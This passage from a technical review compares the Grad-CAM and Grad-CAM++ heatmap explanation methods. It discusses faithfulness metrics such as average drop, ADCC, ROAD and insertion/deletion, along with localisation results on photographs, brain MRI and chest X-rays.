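The same researchers also used heatmaps to train a small network, the student, to imitate a larger one, adding a penalty for differences between the two networks' heatmaps. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, the student's error was 6.78% without the penalty, 6.74% with Grad-CAM++ heatmaps and 6.86% with Grad-CAM heatmaps. The difference between Grad-CAM++ and Grad-CAM is 12 of the 10,000 test images, which could easily be chance. On VOC 2007, Grad-CAM++ heatmaps raised the student's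 mean average precision substantially, from 0.31 to 0.42, but the paper gives no Grad-CAM result for comparison.

### Larger heatmaps lose less confidence

Grad-CAM++ tends to highlight larger areas than Grad-CAM, so it could do well in the masking test simply by leaving more of the photograph visible.

In *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021) demonstrated the problem with a deliberately useless method called Fake-CAM. For every network and image, its heatmap is 1 at every pixel except the top left one, which is 0. On the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, its average drop with ResNet-50 was 0.38, against 12.82 for Grad-CAM++ and 32.99 for Grad-CAM. It also had the best increase in confidence, 47.54%, because removing one corner pixel changes the confidence very slightly, and almost half of these changes are upward.

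To account for size, Poppi and colleagues measure a heatmap's complexity, its average brightness over all pixels. With ResNet-50, complexity was 43.99% for Grad-CAM++ and 22.24% for Grad-CAM, so Grad-CAM++ let through about twice as much of the photograph.

Their third measure, coherency, tests whether a heatmap stays the same when the method runs again on the masked image. It is the correlation between the two heatmaps, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The combined score, ADCC, is the harmonic mean of the three measures, with complexity and average drop subtracted from 1 so that higher is better:

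ADCC = 3 / ( 1/coherency + 1/(1 − complexity) + 1/(1 − average drop) )

For Grad-CAM++ with ResNet-50, the three terms are 0.978, 0.560 and 0.872, and their harmonic mean is 0.759. For Grad-CAM they are 0.828, 0.778 and 0.670, with a harmonic mean of 0.753. Grad-CAM++ has better coherency and confidence, but its higher complexity roughly offsets those gains. A harmonic mean is low if any one term is low, so Fake-CAM, with a complexity of almost 100%, scores only 0.01%.

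| Network | Average drop, Grad-CAM | Average drop, Grad-CAM++ | Complexity, Grad-CAM | Complexity, Grad-CAM++ | ADCC, Grad-CAM | ADCC, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 66.42 | 32.88 | 15.65 | 26.33 | 53.52 | 75.65 |
| ResNet-18 | 42.90 | 17.85 | 23.04 | 44.63 | 69.98 | 74.24 |
| ResNet-50 | 32.99 | 12.82 | 22.24 | 43.99 | 75.27 | 75.86 |
| ResNet-101 | 29.38 | 11.38 | 22.51 | 43.94 | 76.40 | 76.34 |
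| ResNeXt-50 | 28.06 | 11.12 | 25.57 | 48.66 | 76.09 | 73.16 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 24.12 | 9.74 | 25.45 | 46.27 | 77.62 | 74.61 |

Grad-CAM++ clearly beats Grad-CAM with VGG-16, the two tie with the deeper ResNets, and Grad-CAM leads with ResNeXt, a later variant of ResNet. Judged by average drop alone, Grad-CAM++ would have won all six comparisons by a wide margin.

The average drops also differ from those in the original paper. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the two studies report similar figures for Grad-CAM, 30.36 and 32.99, but 28.90 and 12.82 for Grad-CAM++. The published formula and its authors' program give nearly the same heatmap for this network, so the program's extra rescaling step cannot explain the gap. The cause may be the trained weights or the masking. For example, multiplying the image by the heatmap before subtracting the average colour turns hidden areas black, while multiplying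 afterwards turns them grey.

ADCC reduces the advantage of large heatmaps but does not remove it. Fake-CAM still scores almost perfectly on two of ADCC's three terms, average drop and coherency. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) exploited this with HalfCAM, a heatmap that is 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel at 0 and one at 1, so it dims the photograph almost evenly. If this lowered the network's confidence by 10%, HalfCAM's coherency of 1 and complexity of 0.5 would give it an ADCC of about 0.73, close to the scores of real methods. On 1,000 ImageNet images and four networks, HalfCAM's average drops and ADCC scores were comparable to those of real methods.

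Zhang, Torres and colleagues also criticised average drop and increase in confidence in *Opti-CAM* (2023). Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues omitted both from their 2026 comparison for that reason. A newer measure, average gain, records how much confidence rises after masking instead of how often it rises. Fake-CAM would score close to zero on it, because confidence can barely rise when the photograph is almost unchanged. Researchers still use the older measures. *JAFAR* (2025), which presents a method for enlarging feature maps, includes average drop and ADCC alongside average gain.

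### Comparing equal shares of the photograph

Chattopadhyay and colleagues controlled for size in a separate test that kept the same share of pixels for both methods. For each heatmap, they removed the share θ of pixels with the lowest heatmap values and left the rest at full brightness. With θ = 0.7, for example, the network receives only the 30% of the photograph with the highest heatmap values. They then recorded what percentage of the original confidence remained for values of θ between 0 and 1. At every value, Grad-CAM++ kept at least as much confidence as Grad-CAM.

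This result answers the objection better than the average drops do, though the paper only plots it as a curve and gives no numbers. The procedure has a flaw that should put Grad-CAM++ at a disadvantage. Grad-CAM's final ReLU can set a large part of a heatmap to exactly zero. If 60% of the pixels are zero and θ is 0.5, the threshold is also zero, no pixel lies below it, and the network receives the whole photograph. Grad-CAM++ heatmaps have fewer zeros, so they benefit from this less often.

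In *Score-CAM*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) used a similar restriction and got a less favourable result for Grad-CAM++. They blacked out half the pixels in each photograph and multiplied the rest by the heatmap. On 2,000 ImageNet photographs with VGG-16, the average drop was 45.5 for Grad-CAM++ and 47.8 for Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM++'s lead of 2.3 points is much smaller than the 9.7 points in the original study. Grad-CAM did slightly better on increase in confidence, 19.6% against 18.9%. The two studies used different images and trained weights, so limiting the area may not be the only reason the lead was smaller. A brighter heatmap also still lets through more of the pixels that remain.

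### Insertion and deletion

In 2018, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced two measures that use only the order in which a heatmap ranks the pixels. Deletion removes pixels from the photograph, starting with the highest-ranked, and tracks the probability of the class. If the heatmap is faithful, the probability falls quickly, so a small area under the curve is good. Insertion starts from a blank or blurred image and restores pixels in the same order. If the heatmap is faithful, the probability should rise quickly, so a large area is good. Every method removes or restores the same number of pixels at each step, and dimming or brightening a whole heatmap doesn't change its scores.

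The equal-share test in the original paper is close to insertion, since it shows the network the highest-ranked part of the photograph at several sizes. Later studies disagree on which method does better:

| Study | Network and images | Insertion, Grad-CAM | Insertion, Grad-CAM++ | Deletion, Grad-CAM | Deletion, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | VGG-16, 2,000 from ImageNet | 0.357 | 0.346 | 0.089 | 0.082 |
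| Poppi and colleagues | VGG-16, 50,000 from ImageNet | 0.196 | 0.366 | 0.111 | 0.088 |
| Poppi and colleagues | ResNet-50, 50,000 from ImageNet | 0.485 | 0.535 | 0.175 | 0.141 |
| Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues | EfficientNet-B1, 180 brain MRI slices | 0.823 | 0.766 | 0.465 | 0.515 |
| Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues | EfficientNet-B0, 180 from VOC 2012 | 0.837 | 0.821 | 0.361 | 0.372 |

Poppi and colleagues found Grad-CAM++ ahead on both measures for all six of their networks, but Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues found Grad-CAM ahead on both for their two networks. *Abs-CAM* (2022) also reports better insertion and deletion scores for Grad-CAM, averaged over 5,500 images. Insertion was 0.463 for Grad-CAM and 0.448 for Grad-CAM++, and deletion was 0.111 and 0.118. The average drops were nearly equal, at 41.5 for Grad-CAM and 40.8 for Grad-CAM++.

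Two studies of small, specialised networks favour Grad-CAM more strongly. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), which used 200 test images, insertion was 0.888 for Grad-CAM and 0.774 for Grad-CAM++, and average drop was 53.71 for Grad-CAM and 97.40 for Grad-CAM++. Here the Grad-CAM++ heatmaps were smaller and kept closely to the fingers, while Grad-CAM's covered the whole hand and a little beyond. The researchers conclude that the network used the whole hand, so the Grad-CAM++ heatmaps left out evidence it needed. *AgroVisNet* (2026) reports a similar result for a network that recognises plant diseases from leaves, with average drops of 41.5 for Grad-CAM and 61.6 for Grad-CAM++.

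The sign-language result shows that Grad-CAM++ does not always produce the larger heatmap. Here Grad-CAM did, and it also had the lower average drop, so the result again fits the objection about size. But size cannot explain Grad-CAM's better insertion score, because insertion compares equal numbers of pixels.

### Possible reasons for the reversal

Wang and colleagues found Grad-CAM ahead of Grad-CAM++ on insertion in 2019, so the results do not divide neatly into early studies favoring Grad-CAM++ and later ones favoring Grad-CAM. Like Poppi and colleagues, they used VGG-16 and ImageNet. The two teams report similar insertion scores for Grad-CAM++ (0.346 in Wang, 0.366 in Poppi) but very different ones for Grad-CAM (0.357 and 0.196). A different way of blanking out pixels would probably have changed both methods' scores, so the disagreement more likely comes from how each team computed Grad-CAM,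 for instance whether it took the feature maps before or after the last ReLU. This would not explain why Grad-CAM++ also led on the ResNet and ResNeXt networks, by 2 to 9 points on insertion.

The type of network is a plausible cause of the 2026 results. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues used EfficientNet, whose feature maps contain negative activations that can make the Grad-CAM++ formula unstable. The network's curved activation function also makes the formula inexact. Because of the negative activations, they do not count XGrad-CAM's poor results against that method, but they do not apply the same caution to Grad-CAM++.

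The type of image may also matter. Grad-CAM scored higher than Grad-CAM++ on insertion by 0.057 on brain scans but only 0.016 on VOC photographs. A network that has to tell tumour types apart in similar-looking scans may depend more on evidence against the other types, which Grad-CAM++ cannot subtract. With 180 images in each set, the small difference on VOC could also be due to chance. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues tested whether their own method differed significantly from each of the others, but did not test Grad-CAM against Grad-CAM++.

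What replaces the removed pixels can also affect the ranking. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, compared Grad-CAM with Gradient Attention Rollout, a method for transformer networks, and found that which one did better on deletion depended on the replacement. For later experiments, the researchers chose attention masking, which prevents a transformer from using the removed patches. A convolutional network has no attention to mask, so each removed pixel has to be replaced with some value. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues consider deletion especially unreliable for MRI because blank or blurred tissue is unlike anything the network saw in training.

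### Tests with known evidence

When researchers know which pixels carry the evidence, they can check the measures themselves. Domeniconi and colleagues built a dataset for which this is known by placing circles, squares and triangles, filled or empty, on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. The network has to identify which of the six kinds of shape is present. The shapes' colour, size, rotation and position are random, and all six classes share the same range of backgrounds, so the background doesn't reveal the class. The networks classified about 99% of new images correctly, so they must have used the shapes.

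The researchers then computed heatmaps with ten methods on four networks and compared each one with the outline of the shape. A good measure of faithfulness should give high scores to the heatmaps that match the shape best. Of all the measures, average drop agreed least with the known evidence. It also came last on FunnyBirds, a collection of artificial birds whose parts researchers can remove one at a time to see how the network responds.

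The low correlation weakens the main evidence in the original paper but does not show that Grad-CAM is the more faithful method. Domeniconi and colleagues did not include plain Grad-CAM in these tests. They also took the heatmaps from an early stage of each network, which has a finer grid, whereas most users use the last convolutional layer. The outline is also an imperfect reference for the correct heatmap, because a network might recognise a triangle from one corner.

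Their proposed replacement for ADCC, called ARCC, replaces average drop with a measure called ROAD. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROAD because the shape of a removed region can reveal the class. If a heatmap outlines a bird and the test blacks out exactly that region, the network may recognise the bird from its silhouette. ROAD fills the region with a noisy blend of the surrounding pixels to make its edge harder to see.

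In the version that Domeniconi and colleagues use, the program removes the lowest-ranked 20% of the pixels and records the network's confidence, then does the same for the highest-ranked 20%. If the confidences are 0.9 and 0.3, the difference is 0.6. The ROAD score is the average of these differences for 20, 40, 60 and 80% of the pixels. The combined score is

ARCC = 3 / ( 1/coherency + 1/(1 − complexity) + 1/ROAD )

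Fake-CAM, HalfCAM and a heatmap of random values all scored low on both ROAD and ARCC. ARCC agreed best with the known evidence on the synthetic shapes, and did about as well as ROAD on FunnyBirds. Unlike ROAD, ARCC depends on the heatmap's brightness. When the researchers raised every value in a Grad-CAM++ heatmap to the power 1/8, which brightens the heatmap without changing the order of its pixels, ROAD stayed at 0.71 while ARCC fell from 0.83 to 0.63.

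ARCC's penalty for complexity suits the synthetic dataset, where the shapes are often small. It would be misleading for a network that uses a large area, such as the sign-language network that relied on the whole hand, because a faithful heatmap would have to be large and would get a lower ARCC score for its size.

ROAD also has weaknesses. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that blurring a heatmap improved its ROAD result in most comparisons, although blurring adds no information about the network. A method with smoother or broader heatmaps could therefore still have an unfair advantage. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) reports that ROAD's ranking of eight methods changed across network-dataset pairs, so a result from one pair may not hold for another.

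### A test that could settle the question

An experiment to explain the reversal would run Grad-CAM, positive-gradient Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ on the same images with both ResNet-50 and EfficientNet. For EfficientNet, it would take the feature maps both before and after the activation function, and it would repeat the insertion and deletion tests with several replacements for the removed pixels. If Grad-CAM's lead disappeared with feature maps taken after the activation function, negative activations would be the likely cause. If positive-gradient Grad-CAM also fell behind Grad-CAM, the cause would be the loss of negative gradients, not the cell coefficients.

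To decide which method is more faithful, researchers would also need to test both on networks whose evidence is known. The synthetic shapes would work if the test included plain Grad-CAM and used the last convolutional layer. The shapes should range from small to large, so that neither compact nor broad heatmaps have an advantage. The masked VGG-16, which cannot use the bottom of the image, already provides one such result, and it favours Grad-CAM.

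Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ can also be compared without masking pixels. They differ only in how they weight the feature maps, so a program can set one map at a time to zero, record how far the class score falls, and check which method's weights agree better with those drops. Khadka, Kacker and colleagues (2026), in *DD-CAM*, use a related procedure to find a small set of feature maps that is enough to preserve a network's answer. They argue that zero is a natural value for an absent feature, whereas an image has no neutral colour. Testing the weights this way would show which method weights the feature maps better, but not whether the heatmap marks the right places.

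### Score-CAM

Wang and colleagues use masking to compute the map weights because, they argue, gradients are a poor guide to how much a feature map contributes. In one of their examples, the feature map with the largest Grad-CAM weight, 0.035, responded to an animal's head. Yet showing the network only the area this map highlighted raised the class score less than showing it only the area highlighted by either of two maps with smaller weights, 0.027 and 0.021.

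Score-CAM enlarges each feature map to the size of the photograph, rescales it to between 0 and 1, and multiplies the photograph by it. The network then computes the class score S of this masked image. With I for the photograph, M_k for the enlarged feature map and B for a blank image, the contribution and weight of map k are

C_k = S(I ⊙ M_k) − S(B)

w_k = exp(C_k) / Σ_l exp(C_l)

where l runs over all the feature maps. As in the other methods, the heatmap is the weighted sum of the feature maps after ReLU. The exponential strongly favours the best masks, since a map whose contribution is 3 higher than another's gets about 20 times the weight. All the weights are positive, so Score-CAM cannot subtract a feature map that counts against the class, though it can make its weight very small.

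When Wang and colleagues blacked out half of the pixels, Score-CAM had an average drop of 31.5, against 45.5 for Grad-CAM++. Larger heatmaps do not explain this lead, because Poppi and colleagues found that with VGG-16, Score-CAM had both lower complexity (20.27% against 26.33%) and a lower average drop (26.13 against 32.88). Its insertion score was also better, at 0.470 against 0.366, but its deletion score was slightly worse. On ADCC, Score-CAM was the best real method for VGG-16 and all three ResNets, while Grad-CAM was best for both ResNeXt networks.

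These results partly reflect Score-CAM's design. Score-CAM gives the most weight to feature maps that keep the class score high when used as masks, and average drop measures how well their weighted sum keeps the confidence high when used the same way. Tests with known evidence are a more independent check. On the masked VGG-16, Score-CAM marked the unseen strip less than Grad-CAM++ did, but still marked it.

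Score-CAM needs no backward pass, which helps when a network has been converted to a deployment format such as ONNX, where Pham notes that gradient methods can be hard to use. It instead needs a forward pass for every feature map, which means 512 masked images for VGG-16 and 2,048 for ResNet-50. A program can process these in batches, but Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues still measured 7.5 seconds per brain scan, compared with 0.92 seconds for Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++. At those speeds, heatmaps for 10,000 scans would take about 21 hours instead of two and a half.

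## Whether Grad-CAM++ finds whole objects, several objects and small targets

Chattopadhyay and colleagues designed Grad-CAM++ to cover whole objects and to find every object of a class in a photograph. Testing these localisation claims requires boxes or outlines drawn by people, and the results depend heavily on how researchers compare the heatmaps with those drawings.

### Overlap, pointing game and lift

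Overlap, also known as intersection over union, requires a threshold, such as half of the heatmap's maximum. Every pixel above the threshold counts as marked, and

overlap = (marked pixels inside the box) / (pixels in the box + marked pixels outside it)

A perfect match scores 1. The pointing game uses only the brightest pixel. An image counts as a hit if that pixel lies inside the box or outline, and the score is the percentage of hits. Lift uses all the brightness values and needs no threshold:

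lift = (share of the heatmap's brightness that falls on the object) / (share of the image that the object covers)

If a tumour covers 4% of a scan and receives 8% of the heatmap's brightness, the lift is 2. A uniform heatmap has a lift of 1.

The measures can rank the same heatmaps differently. Suppose an image is divided into 100 squares, the object's box covers 44 of them, and each heatmap marks some squares with equal brightness and leaves the rest dark.

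| Heatmap | Marked inside the box | Marked outside | Overlap | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compact | 16 | 0 | 16/44 = 0.36 | 2.27 |
| Broad | 40 | 26 | 40/70 = 0.57 | 1.38 |
| Whole image | 44 | 56 | 44/100 = 0.44 | 1 |

The compact heatmap lies entirely within the object, but it has the lowest overlap because it leaves most of the box unmarked. A broad heatmap loses its advantage in overlap when the object is small. If the box covered only 4 squares and both heatmaps included all of them, the compact one would have an overlap of 4/16 = 0.25 and the broad one 4/66 = 0.06.

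### Whole objects

Chattopadhyay and colleagues measured overlap on the PASCAL VOC 2012 validation photographs, using a VGG-16 they had adapted to the dataset's 20 classes. They kept only photographs with a box for at least one of the network's five most likely classes.

| Threshold (share of the maximum) | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.28 |

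They take the growing gap at higher thresholds to mean that Grad-CAM shows objects too faintly. That is a fair reading, but any compact heatmap loses marked area quickly as the threshold rises, whether or not it is in the right place. With the best of the three thresholds for each method, Grad-CAM++ scores 0.38 and Grad-CAM scores 0.33, a gap half as large as when both use a threshold of 0.25.

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues later repeated the comparison with EfficientNet-B0 on 1,401 photographs from the same collection. The boxes covered 44.4% of the image on average. The values for lift and the share of brightness are medians.

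| Measure | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap at threshold 0.3 | 50.3% | 52.1% |
| Overlap at threshold 0.5 | 37.75% | 42.75% |
| Overlap at threshold 0.7 | 20.1% | 23.6% |
| Share of brightness inside the box | 71.2% | 64.5% |
| Lift | 1.53 | 1.40 |
| Pointing game | 89.0% | 88.2% |

At a threshold of 0.5, Grad-CAM++ had the highest overlap of the methods in the study. However, marking the entire image would have scored 44.4%, because the overlap is then the share of the image that the box covers. Grad-CAM++ beat that score only at the lowest threshold, where it led Grad-CAM by less than two points. Its lower lift shows that it also put more of its brightness outside the box.

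The ranking was different for the 186 photographs whose objects covered less than a tenth of the image. At a threshold of 0.3, overlap was 15.9% for Grad-CAM++ and 22.2% for Grad-CAM, and at 0.5 it was 25.4% and 28.5%. Grad-CAM++ led only at 0.7, where the threshold had removed most of its excess area. One would expect this from a method that highlights larger areas regardless of object size.

Boxes also favour broad heatmaps because they include the background around an object. Cai and Abhayaratne (2025), in *Region-CAM*, compared heatmaps with exact outlines and gave each method its own best threshold. They measured the average overlap across all classes, counting the background as a class. Grad-CAM++ scored slightly lower than Grad-CAM in all three tests: 43.6% against 44.8% on the VOC 2012 training photographs, 41.4% against 42.8% on the validation photographs, and 25.5% against 26.2%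 on COCO, a larger collection with 80 kinds of object.

On the training photographs, Grad-CAM++ had lower overlap than Grad-CAM for the background (66% against 73%) and people (29% against 41%), but higher overlap for sofas (44% against 37%). Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, Grad-CAM++ was slightly ahead, at 26.8% against 25.6%, so it is less affected by a badly chosen threshold.

Grad-CAM++ also does better than Grad-CAM in the ImageNet box test, where the network must name the right class and the box drawn from the heatmap must overlap the true one by at least half. Grad-CAM++ was right for 45.4% of the images and Grad-CAM for 43.6%, according to figures that Cai and Abhayaratne collected for VGG-16. Grad-CAM++ therefore helps a little to put a box round a large object, but it does not trace objects more accurately, and for small ones the extra area usually makes the results worse.

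### Several objects of one class

To show how Grad-CAM++ handles photographs with several objects of one class, Chattopadhyay and colleagues rely mainly on example images. In groups of dogs, which they caption as successes of the method, Grad-CAM++ highlights animals that Grad-CAM leaves dark. They also include photographs for AlexNet and ResNet-50. These examples show that Grad-CAM++ can find objects that Grad-CAM misses, but the paper does not count the objects found and missed, so it is unclear how often this happens.

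The overlap results include photographs with several boxes of the same class, but they are poor evidence of whether Grad-CAM++ finds every object. Suppose one dog covers 30% of a photograph and another covers 5%. A heatmap that marks the large dog exactly and leaves out the small one has an overlap of 30/35 = 0.86. It also scores a hit in the pointing game and reaches the highest possible lift, even though it misses one of the two dogs.

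In later comparisons, Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues break their results down by object size and class, and Cai and Abhayaratne by class and threshold, but neither team does so by the number of objects. The nearest measurement is in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022), which compared seven heatmap methods with radiologists. In the preprint, Grad-CAM fell furthest behind the radiologists on findings that appeared in several places on one X-ray, were small, or had complicated shapes. The abstract of the journal version mentions only size and shape.

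That analysis concerns Grad-CAM, so it supports the criticism of the older method more than the claim for Grad-CAM++. If Grad-CAM++ had solved the problem, we might expect it to do better in the same benchmark, but Grad-CAM generally located the findings more accurately.

A direct test would use photographs with at least two bounding boxes of the same class and count the boxes containing a pixel above a threshold, such as half the heatmap's maximum. A heatmap that was bright everywhere would mark every object, so the test would need thresholds at which both methods mark the same area. Even a good result would be evidence only about localisation, since Grad-CAM++ also highlighted second animals that the masked VGG-16 could not use.

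### Small targets and the grid

A heatmap has one value per cell before a program enlarges it, so no choice of map weights can show detail finer than a cell. The number of cells that a target occupies is

n = ρ · N

where ρ is the share of the image that the target covers and N is the number of cells in the grid. A target that covers 1.41% of the image occupies 2.8 cells on VGG-16's 14×14 grid, but only 0.9 on an 8×8 grid. This is the average for pituitary tumours in the brain scans that Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues used with EfficientNet-B1.

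In an enlarged heatmap, the brightest pixel lies at the centre of a cell, so a hit in the pointing game is possible only if the target contains a cell centre. A target narrower than a cell can lie between two centres. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues estimate that a target should span about two cells in each direction (four in all) for the last layer to be enough. They allow this margin because each cell of the last grid summarises a 2×2 block of the grid before it.

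Over all 859 scans, Grad-CAM++ did slightly better than Grad-CAM, with a median lift of 1.76 against 1.65 and a pointing-game score of 23.6% against 19.9%. The three types of tumour differ widely, though:

| Tumour | Cells on the 8×8 grid | Lift, Grad-CAM | Lift, Grad-CAM++ | Pointing game, Grad-CAM | Pointing game, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glioma | 2.47 | 1.30 | 1.85 | 9.4% | 15.4% |
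| Meningioma | 2.98 | 3.01 | 3.15 | 46.9% | 53.1% |
| Pituitary | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 1.3% | 0.7% |

For gliomas, Grad-CAM++ had the highest lift of any method in the study. For pituitary tumours, its peak fell inside the tumour in 2 of 300 scans. A pixel picked at random would fall inside the tumour more often, since the tumours cover 1.41% of the image.

The grid cannot fully explain this failure, although Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues attribute it to the grid. A compact target with an area of 0.9 cells contains a cell centre in about 90% of random positions, so a heatmap with its peak in the right cell would usually score a hit. The weights must also be part of the problem, because HiResCAM, with the same grid and network, had a lift of 1.61 for these tumours, while Grad-CAM++ had 0.38. A lift of 0.38 means that the tumours received less than half the brightness a uniform heatmap would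 give them.

The position of the tumours may be another part of the explanation. The pituitary gland lies on the midline of the head, and in an 8×8 grid the midline of the image falls between two columns of cells. The scans are 240 pixels wide, so the nearest cell centres are 15 pixels to either side. A square tumour of average size is about 28 pixels wide, so if it lies exactly on the midline in a scan seen from the front or above, it reaches only about 14 pixels to each side and just misses both columns of centres. That would lower the pointing-game score of every method that uses this grid, but it wouldn't explain the low lift of Grad-CAM++.

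### Heatmaps from shallower layers

Earlier layers have finer grids. A 56×56 layer has 16 times as many cells as a 14×14 layer. But its filters respond to simple patterns such as edges, which occur both on the object and in the background. If a method gives an edge map a single large weight, the heatmap highlights edges all over the image.

LayerCAM avoids this by giving every cell its own weight, the positive part of its gradient:

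heatmap = ReLU( Σ_k ReLU(g^k) ⊙ A^k )

An edge in the background stays dark if the gradient there is zero or negative. *LayerCAM* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) combines such heatmaps from several depths, so that the deep layers supply the rough location and the shallow ones the detail. In Cai and Abhayaratne's comparison with outlines, LayerCAM scored 54.0% on the VOC training photographs, about ten points more than Grad-CAM++. On the ImageNet boxes, LayerCAM was right for 47.2% of the images.

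The gain depends on a well-chosen threshold. Averaged over all thresholds, LayerCAM's overlap on the VOC training photographs was 26.6%, about the same as Grad-CAM++'s. Cai and Abhayaratne explain that only a few points stay bright after the layers are combined, so a high threshold removes most of the object. Shallow layers also add noise. LayerCAM's heatmaps hardly changed when the classifier head was random, which is another reason for caution, although that test used only the deepest layer.

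RefineCAM, by Domeniconi and colleagues, can build on any method of the CAM family, including Grad-CAM++. It computes a heatmap at a shallow layer and at each of several deeper layers, enlarges them all to the size of the image and multiplies them pixel by pixel, so only places that are bright at every depth stay bright. A pixel with values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 ends up at 0.65. A background edge that is bright only in the shallow layer, with values of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.05, drops to 0.0045.

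The ARCC score combines coherency, low complexity and the pixel-removal measure ROAD, and higher is better. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, RefineCAM changed the ARCC score of Grad-CAM++ as follows.

| Network | Grad-CAM++ at the shallow layer | With RefineCAM |
|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Swin-Tiny (a transformer) | 0.15 | 0.07 |

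The gains are measured against Grad-CAM++ at a shallow layer, where it works badly, so they do not establish an improvement over its usual heatmap from the last layer. Part of the ARCC score also reflects only the heatmap's brightness. When Domeniconi and colleagues replaced the product with the geometric mean, ARCC for Grad-CAM++ fell from 0.63 to 0.57 on a smaller sample. The geometric mean is a root of the product, so it keeps the pixels in the same order and cannot affect ROAD, which means the drop must come from ARCC's other two terms.

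Multiplying the heatmaps can also lose small targets, because any place that is dark in one heatmap is dark in the product. RefineCAM therefore cannot recover what is missing from the deep layer's heatmap, and it would be little help with pituitary tumours that Grad-CAM++ leaves dark in the last layer.

SVD-Fusion CAM adds the heatmaps instead. At each chosen layer, it uses the strongest spatial patterns in the gradients to give every cell of every feature map its own weight. For the brain scans, Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues averaged the heatmaps of a 30×30 and an 8×8 layer, which raised the coverage of a pituitary tumour from 0.9 to 12.7 cells. For photographs, they combined 28×28 and 7×7 layers and gave the 28×28 layer a third of the total weight.

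To check whether the second layer alone was enough, they also added one to SVD-Grad-CAM, an older method that reduces the gradients to one weight per feature map. The table gives pointing-game scores.

| Weights | Layers | Brain tumours | VOC photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per feature map | last only | 20.5% | 90.0% |
| One per feature map | two | 18.7% | 90.5% |
| One per cell | last only | 25.8% | 91.2% |
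| One per cell | two | 43.3% | 94.7% |

The finer layer helped with tumours only when every cell had its own weight. Grad-CAM++ gives each feature map one weight, so just adding a shallower layer to it would probably not help much either, although the researchers did not test this. With SVD-Fusion CAM, the score for pituitary tumours rose from 7.3% to 27.7%, so it still missed the tumour in nearly three out of four scans.

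The second layer helps less as targets grow. In the photographs, it added 21.4 points to the pointing-game score for objects covering less than 5% of the image and 1.0 point for those covering more than 35%. It also improved overlap and the share of brightness inside the box for objects smaller than about four cells, but made both slightly worse over the whole collection. This agrees with the estimate from the grid.

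SVD-Fusion CAM took 944 milliseconds per scan, 3% more than Grad-CAM. Setup is the larger burden, because Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues used 744 scans that already had tumour masks to help choose the layers and their weights. The other methods were not tuned this way, which gives SVD-Fusion CAM some advantage in the comparison. On the brain scans, adding the second layer also worsened the deletion score from 0.453 to 0.510, perhaps because following a finely structured heatmap means deleting scattered pixels rather than a whole region.

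Cai and Abhayaratne go further with Region-CAM, which groups pixels with similar features and gives every pixel in a group the same brightness. It reached an overlap of 60.1% on the VOC training photographs, compared with 43.6% for Grad-CAM++. But the grouping can brighten areas the classifier didn't use. If a network recognises a sheep by its head, Region-CAM may still brighten the fleece. That is useful for cutting objects out of photographs, but it makes the heatmap less reliable as an explanation.

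### Comparisons with radiologists

Medical images are a demanding test because findings are often small and specialists can outline them. Saporta and colleagues had two radiologists outline ten kinds of finding on chest X-rays from Stanford's CheXpert collection. A separate group of radiologists outlined the same findings, which gave a human score to compare with the heatmaps' scores. Saporta and colleagues counted only findings the network had detected, so that its missed diagnoses would not lower the heatmaps' scores.

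They tested Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ with three types of network, each an ensemble of 30 trained copies. Grad-CAM with DenseNet-121 generally performed best, but all seven heatmap methods did significantly worse than the radiologists. Even the best combination's overlap was on average 26.6% lower than the radiologists', and its pointing-game score was 29.4% lower. The gap in overlap was widest for lung lesions, at 76.2%. For consolidation, a clouding of the lung that tends to cover a larger area, the heatmaps agreed with the reference outlines better than the second group of radiologists did.

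These results are from 2022, but a newer study suggests the problem remains. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested Grad-CAM, but not Grad-CAM++, using the same outlines and a newly trained DenseNet-121. The Grad-CAM peak fell inside the outline for 57.5% of 520 findings, compared with 88.8% for the points radiologists chose.

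The scores again depended on the finding. On X-rays from the hospital where the network was trained, the peak was in the right place for 96.4% of enlarged hearts, but on X-rays from Vietnam, it was right for only 5.3% of cases of pleural thickening, which forms a thin layer along the edge of the lung. The network's last grid had 10×10 cells, each 32 pixels wide, so a thin layer could easily pass between the cell centres.

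*I-AI* (2023) compares heatmaps with records of where radiologists look on chest X-rays, and describes the Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ heatmaps as unreliable. Its own system scored much higher, but that system learns to predict the radiologists' attention and uses the prediction to mask the image before classification. Grad-CAM++ is meant to show what an existing classifier used, which may not be what a radiologist would look at.

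A heatmap can therefore agree poorly with a mask and still be faithful, as with the boat classifier that relied on water. Domeniconi and colleagues argue that if every X-ray with a tumour also had a small cross at the bottom, a faithful heatmap would mark the cross and miss the tumour.

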